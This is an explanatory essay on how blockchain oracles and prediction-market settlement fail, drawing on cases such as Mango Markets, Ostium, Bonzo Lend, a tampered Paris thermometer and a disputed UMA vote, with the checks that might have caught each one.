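In the dispute over President Zelensky's suit, by contrast, the traders all had the same photographs and disagreed only about what counts as a suit. The market's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, but journalists disagreed too. The token holders' decision for "no" determined who got paid but did not show that "yes" was false.

Neither more evidence nor larger deposits would have helped. Liu and colleagues point out that when a question has no single right answer, there is no clear basis for punishing voters for a wrong one. They also mention a Polymarket market on whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin by a deadline. Strategy made a sale in time but disclosed it only after the deadline. Polymarket settled the market as "no", and traders sued.

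Liu and colleagues suggest settling the wording beforehand, with named sources, exact deadlines and rules for borderline cases. But Polymarket's rules can change after trading begins. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, affecting 1,350 questions. Most came before anyone had proposed a result, but a few came while a proposal was open to challenge. An agent that acts on a definition should therefore record which version it used.

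### Errors that nobody challenged

A dispute rate, like a warehouse's history of corrections, can reflect only the errors that somebody noticed, so a 1% rate does not mean that 99% of the results were right.

Comparing first proposals with final results doesn't solve the problem, because a false proposal that nobody disputes becomes the final result and counts as an agreement. For this reason, Nechepurenko declines to treat agreement rates as accuracy rates, even though the two matched in at least 99.7% of settled cases each month from September to November 2025 in the newest version of Polymarket's software. The blockchain records also don't show when the outside evidence became available, so they can't be used to count the premature proposals that nobody disputed.

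Somebody would have to check a random sample of undisputed results against outside evidence to estimate the number of unchallenged errors. If 300 checks found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That would mean nearly 1,600 wrong results among the 157,843 undisputed proposals, about as many as there were disputes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without an error. At $4 per check, the cost of twenty minutes' work in the earlier example, the total would be $12,000.

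Such an audit is feasible for Polymarket because match reports and election results remain available for years. The reviews in ERC-8004 would be harder to audit, since most cite no transaction that an auditor could look up. Last year's stock entries for Warehouse 7 would be harder still, except for mornings with surviving photographs or delivery records.

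## Incident reports: false facts that ledgers recorded faithfully

Errors that nobody challenges sometimes come to light anyway, because somebody loses money. In each case below, a program or a vote relied on something false or misleading, money changed hands, and the ledger kept an accurate record of what people had submitted to it. The cases differ in where the trouble started:

| Case | Where the trouble started | Money involved | What the ledger recorded correctly | Missing check |
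|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets, October 2022 | The exchanges that set the price | About $110 million borrowed | The trades and the loans | A limit on loans against a token that one buyer could move |
| Ostium, July 2026 | The computers that supply signed prices | $23.75 million stolen | The false prices and the payouts | A comparison with Bitcoin's public price |
| Bonzo Lend, July 2026 | The program that checks signatures | About $9 million stolen | The false price and the loans | A rule rejecting empty signatures |
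| Paris temperature, April 2026 | Apparently the thermometer | About $1.4 million in bets | The bets | A comparison with a nearby station |
| Minerals deal, March 2025 | The vote on the result | About $7 million in trading | The proposal, the challenge and the votes | A review by somebody outside the vote |

The sums in the last two rows measure betting activity, not losses.

### Prices that one buyer could move

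Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain that accepted customers' paper profits as security for loans. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take opposite sides of a large bet on MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought MNGO heavily on the three exchanges that Mango's oracle used to price the token, and the price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour. One account showed an enormous profit, and Mango's software lent him about $110 million of other customers' deposits against it. When the buying stopped, the price collapsed and the security became nearly worthless. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved.

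The oracle worked as intended, since people really had traded at those prices. Taking the median of the three exchanges wouldn't have helped, because the same buyer was active on all of them. Mango needed an estimate of how much it could get for the tokens if it had to sell them. Suppose a token last sold for $1, but all the standing offers to buy it add up to $1 million. A borrower's 100 million tokens then count as $100 million, although nobody could sell them for more than $1 million. A cap on loans against MNGO, based on how much of it the market could absorb, would have kept the loss small.

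In April 2024, a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but in May 2025 the trial judge overturned all three verdicts. The judge ruled that prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong district. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved a false representation to Mango, whose software lent automatically. The ruling does not make the price fair, but it suggests that someone who loses money to a rigged price may be unable to point to a false statement by anybody.

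Other lenders have since lost money to the same weakness. According to Bankless' *Lending Market 'Blend' Suffers $10M+ Exploit*, an attacker raised the price of the token USTRY from $1.05 to over $100 in a single transaction, and the lending service Blend lost about $10.8 million. Using a five-minute average price would have given only partial protection, because a false price lasting five seconds would have raised the average to $2.70, more than twice the true value.

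### Valid signatures on false prices

Ostium lets customers bet on the prices of currencies, shares, commodities and Bitcoin without owning them. It pays winnings from a pool of USDC, a token worth one dollar. Other people have deposited this USDC in return for a share of the pool. Smart contracts handle the bets, but the prices come from computers outside the blockchain.

Ostium published its own account of the July theft two weeks later. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) summarises the sequence:

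1. An attacker gained unauthorised access to the outside computers and used it to submit false Bitcoin prices.
2. The attacker tested the false prices with a position of 100 USDC, which made a profit of about 898 USDC.
3. One large batch of trades then took about $11.9 million from the pool.
4. Six more rounds brought the total to $23.75 million.
5. Ostium's automatic monitoring detected the trades and prevented further withdrawals.

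The exploit took about five minutes, from 14:18 to 14:23 UTC on 15 July, according to QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026). Ostium found no evidence of a fault in its smart contracts. Customers' deposits were in separate contracts, so the loss fell on the people who had funded the pool.

Galaxy Research's *Ostium Left an Opening for Exploiters and $24m Went Out the Door* explains that the contracts checked only whether an approved signer had signed each price report, not whether the price was accurate. Galaxy Research, part of a crypto investment firm, concludes that the attacker held an approved signing key and a second credential needed to deliver reports. Every signature was therefore valid, as with a hijacked stock system at Warehouse 7.

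Bitcoin's price is public, so a program could have compared each report with a second provider's figure. That check would have to be strict, because customers can bet many times what they deposit. Someone with a position 100 times their deposit gains nine times the deposit when the price rises by 9%, so a rule that tolerated differences of up to 10% could have let through a profit as large as the one in the attacker's test. Galaxy Research also describes the false report as dated in the future, which a comparison with the blockchain's own clock might have caught.

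Anyone can still read the false prices in the trade records. *The Ostium Exploit* (Sawinyh, 2026), published on the day of the theft, reconstructs the trades from those records, but nobody can tell from the records alone how the false prices got into the system. To find that out, Ostium had to investigate its own computers, which the intruder had accessed.

### Whether to slow down payments

A limit on how fast money could leave Ostium's pool would have capped the loss even if every price check had failed. With a limit of $1 million an hour, a five-minute theft would have taken at most $1 million.

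Galaxy Research opposes such limits. It argues that the limits treat honest customers as suspects, since a program can't distinguish a thief's withdrawal from anyone else's. It also argues that they let a service decide when people can withdraw their own money. Regulators could then demand that the service use this power to freeze accounts. Customers who had to wait might also sell their claims, creating a new market with its own risks.

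These objections are reasonable from people who chose a service so that no company could hold up their money. They are weaker against a limit that applies automatically and equally to everyone, and Ostium could evidently stop withdrawals already. The buyers at Warehouse 7 have even less reason to object, because they already depend on a warehouse and a delivery firm, and an hour's delay on unusually large orders would rarely do them much harm. The delay would give somebody time to telephone the warehouse.

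### A check that accepted an empty signature

Five days before the Ostium theft, an attacker took money from Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera network, without controlling any approved key. Bonzo's customers deposit one kind of token and borrow others, up to a share of the deposit's value. Bonzo took the price of one token, SAUCE, from a provider called Supra. Anyone could deliver a Supra price to the ledger if a program there, the verifier, confirmed that Supra's signers had approved it.

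The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) gives the timeline from Bonzo's preliminary report, in US Eastern time on 10 July:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:40 p.m. | The attacker deposits 250 SAUCE, worth a few dollars |
| 8:51 p.m. | The attacker submits a price about a trillion times too high, and the verifier accepts it |
| Seconds later | The attacker borrows 6.63 million USDC and 34.5 million wrapped HBAR, together worth about $9.05 million |
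| 9:36 p.m. | A genuine report restores the correct price |
| 9:41 p.m. | Bonzo pauses lending |

At the false price, the deposit was worth trillions of dollars. The signature on the report was all zeros, but a programming fault made the verifier accept it. Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, by an anonymous author, quotes Supra's own account of the incident, in which Supra concedes that one simple check "alone would have prevented this attack". Supra has since added that check and two others.

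Bonzo could also have protected itself by refusing any price more than double the previous one. An attacker who could send several false reports could still have raised the price from $3 to more than $12 million in 22 doublings. But if Bonzo accepted only one report every ten minutes, this would have taken over three and a half hours, whereas Bonzo paused lending 50 minutes after the false price arrived.

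A second price provider would have been another defence. Rekt notes that Bonzo used Chainlink for some of its tokens, whereas SAUCE depended on Supra alone. The security firm QuillAudits recommends getting prices from two sources for every token that customers can borrow against, and comparing them before the service uses either. Somebody must decide in advance what happens when the two disagree. Stopping new loans until they agree is the safest rule, but then a fault at either provider can shut down lending.

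Supra's chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, says the faulty program had been on the public ledger for two years. Anyone could have read it, but Rekt found no record that an auditor had. Bonzo's bug bounty excluded other companies' programs, so Bonzo would not have paid anyone for reporting the fault. Tobkin suspects that the attacker found it with the help of AI, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

Hedera said its network had worked properly. That is true, because its nodes correctly agreed that the verifier had accepted a price of a trillion HBAR for one SAUCE.

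### A thermometer at an airport

In Paris, the suspected interference happened before any computer handled the data. Polymarket takes bets on the city's highest temperature each day. Until 19 April 2026, it settled them using readings from a weather station that Météo-France, the national forecasting agency, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the station's temperature readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, setting each day's high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on the second evening, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's high. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual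 amount for Paris in April.

Some of what followed is on record:

- Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency told DL News that it had based its complaint partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments".
- The complaint, which the agency made to the airport's police, alleges tampering with an automated data-processing system, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, reported for CNN.
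- On 4 May, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to a specialised police office, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services*. ANJ is the French gambling regulator.

The rest is suspicion. People on online forums suggested that somebody had held a portable heat source near the sensor, and NPR (2026) reported in April that the authorities were still working out what had happened. The trader deleted their Polymarket account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. That looks suspicious, but it doesn't show who was at the airport, and someone could have profited from the bets without touching the sensor. ANJ says only that weather sensors "may have been hacked".

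The simultaneous fall in humidity does little to show whether a heater or a real warm wind raised the temperature, because both would affect the humidity sensor in much the same way. Air at, say, 60% relative humidity drops to about 44% when it warms from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without gaining or losing moisture. A second station some distance away is a better check because it would register the wind but not the heater. A rule that delayed payment whenever the two stations' readings diverged sharply would have flagged both evenings.

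Ruben Hallali runs a firm that certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport, and was watching the station because the policies pay out automatically when a reading crosses a set level. Hallali spotted the jumps and reported them to Météo-France. Traders and amateur meteorologists also noticed them, and without those policies the discovery might have depended on these observers.

Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. The bets no longer rely on a sensor that somebody may have learned how to reach, but they still depend on a single thermometer. If the bets used the median of three stations, a cheat would have to interfere with two.

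A station's good record is also less reassuring once people can bet on its readings. Pilots and air traffic controllers had long used the airport's data, and few people had anything to gain by falsifying them. The bets created a motive to do so without adding any protection. The same could happen to a stock count at Warehouse 7. A count that was accurate for years when clerks compiled it for their own use may stop being accurate once a smart contract starts paying out on it.

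### A vote against the public evidence

A Polymarket market asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. No qualifying agreement existed when somebody proposed "yes" as the answer. Somebody else challenged the proposal, but UMA's token holders voted for "yes". Nobody had to tamper with a computer or an instrument to get the false answer recorded. The two governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline. Liu and colleagues use the case as their main example of a settlement that failed although the evidence was public.

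Liu and colleagues explain why such cases are tempting. Once the true result is clear, shares in the false one cost almost nothing. Someone who buys a million shares at two cents each pays $20,000 and collects $1 million if voters approve the false result. Clear evidence therefore makes a false result more profitable to arrange, though it should also make voters less likely to accept one.

That possibility does not prove that anyone arranged this result. Voters may have been hasty, or may have voted with the largest token holders for fear of losing money, as Rahman and colleagues suggested. The vote was wrong in any of these cases, but it would be a fraud only if someone bought votes.

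UMA's supporters rely on the threat to the value of the voters' own tokens, but that threat did not produce the right result here, and those who had bet on "no" lost their money whether the voters were corrupt or mistaken. Supporters can fairly answer that the threat is meant to deter corruption and can't prevent honest mistakes, and that UMA has settled thousands of other disputes, most of them routine.

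The market needed someone with the authority to review the vote, like the second tier that Liu and colleagues propose. More evidence or a better news oracle wouldn't have helped.

### What the records were good for afterwards

After both July thefts, outsiders could trace the stolen money within minutes. Galaxy Research listed all eight of Ostium's payouts, to the dollar for the smaller ones, and found that they went to one account. Bonzo at first announced only that it was investigating volatile markets. Meanwhile, an independent investigator known as Specter noticed millions of dollars moving from Hedera to Ethereum and posted a warning about a possible hack. A company that kept its accounts in a private database could have maintained the explanation about volatile markets for longer.

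SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the thief then exchanged the USDC for Ethereum's currency and sent it to Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a service that pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't match the money going in with the money coming out. According to Rekt, Bonzo's attacker used the same mixer both before and after the theft, so the account's first funding can't be traced either. In both thefts, the ledgers identified the accounts involved but not the people who controlled them.

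They also didn't bring the money back. When the genuine SAUCE price arrived at 9:36, it superseded the false one, but the loans made in between remained valid. The correction came too late, like a noon correction at Warehouse 7 after the lorries have left. Supra offered the thief $100,000 and a promise of no charges in return for the rest. A second account that had borrowed about $1 million at the false price contacted Bonzo and promised to return it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack* reports that Bonzo later announced it would reimburse its customers with help from the Hedera Foundation, so the remedy depended on an organisation having money available.

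In the Paris case, investigators could see from the public record of bets which accounts had profited. NPR could still view the bets from a deleted profile through an internet archive, and trades that Polymarket has settled on a blockchain remain after the trader's profile is gone. If police identify somebody who was near the sensor, they can look for a connection with those accounts, but they would need more than the temperature record and the bets to establish one.

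Vote records are useful in a similar way. Nobody could reverse the minerals decision, but anyone can see how much stake backed each answer, and researchers have used such records to measure how few accounts control UMA's disputes. This evidence helps people decide whether to rely on the same voters again.

### Totals and trends

Immunefi, a company that runs reward programmes for finding software faults, counted a record 207 crypto thefts in the first half of 2026, with losses of about $972 million, according to The Block. The count covers thefts of every kind, so it can't show how many began with a false fact. It also excludes the Ostium and Bonzo Lend incidents, which happened later.

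A few large thefts dominate such totals. In April 2026, attackers stole $292 million in an incident involving KelpDAO, a service whose tokens moved between blockchains over a bridge. If Immunefi counted that loss in full, it makes up 30% of the total for the half-year. The average loss is about $4.7 million with KelpDAO and about $3.3 million without it, so a single large theft could reverse an apparent trend.

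The KelpDAO incident also shows that facts recorded on one ledger are outside facts to another. A bridge releases tokens on one blockchain when it receives a report that somebody has locked up or destroyed tokens on a different one. OpenZeppelin, a security company, found that KelpDAO's contracts had worked as written and that the failure was in the set-up around the bridge. Galaxy Research traces the failure to corrupted servers that supplied the bridge with information. Two agents that use different ledgers would face the same problem. Agent A can check the proofs in its own ledger, but it needs a trustworthy root for agent B's ledger before it can check anything recorded there.

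Galaxy Research sees a pattern in the year's large thefts, in which the smart contracts worked and attackers targeted keys, supporting computers and people instead. The Block describes a similar shift towards weaknesses outside a service's core programs. The Bonzo Lend incident fits this pattern only if "outside" means outside Bonzo's own programs. Its lending contracts worked, but the verifier that failed was also a smart contract, written by Bonzo's supplier.

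Academic work on oracle attacks has focused on rigged markets. Many of these attacks use flash loans, which must be repaid within the same transaction and let people with little money of their own move a price for an instant. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Eshghie and colleagues that divided an oracle's work into five stages and examined seven real attacks. Attackers most often targeted the stage where the oracle selects the value to report. This small sample suggests where to look but can't establish how common each kind of attack is.

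Xiong, Liu and Li also simulated several defences together, including average prices and automatic trading halts, which reduced the error an attacker could cause from about 56% of the price to less than 5%. These defences might well have helped Blend, but even a 5% error can be expensive where customers trade with large amounts of borrowed money. The proposed framework also includes a trusted chip to ensure that data from the source are authentic, but at Charles de Gaulle such a chip would still have signed the 21.9°C reading.

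### Cases that nobody reports

Incident reports cover failures that somebody noticed and thought worth describing, so they leave out the days when an oracle gave the right price. In May, two months before the theft, Ostium said it had handled more than $50 billion in trades. The $23.75 million loss is less than five cents for every $100 of that trading. This ratio is a poor measure of safety, because the same money can trade many times and the people who funded the pool bore the whole loss. But someone who read only the headline would not know how long the system had worked before the theft.

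Small falsehoods are also missing from the reports. A price a trillion times too high is obviously wrong, and a jump of 5°C on a cool evening attracts attention. Somebody who raised a thermometer's reading by half a degree, on a day when half a degree decided the bet, might never appear in any report. We can therefore learn more from the known cases about large, careless frauds than about patient ones.

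The reports often come from companies with a reason to place the fault elsewhere. Ostium said its contracts were not at fault and blamed its outside computers, while Hedera and Bonzo both pointed to Supra. These statements agree with the public records as far as the records go, but outsiders can't use a ledger to check how an intruder got into a company's computers, so Ostium is the only source for that part of its account.

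Hindsight makes the missing checks look more obvious than they were, and a list of failures can't show how much each check helps. Suppose nine out of ten services that lost money had only one source for their prices. If nine out of ten of all services have only one source, the figure gives no reason to think a second source helps. If only half do, single-source services lost money nine times as often as the others. The list of incidents would be the same in both cases, so we could distinguish them only by surveying services that lost nothing.

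Services could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing a log of the prices their checks rejected, with the reason for each rejection and whether the price later proved genuine. The log would show how often the checks stop false prices and how often they delay genuine ones. A second party would also need to write to it, since a company might prefer to record only its successes.
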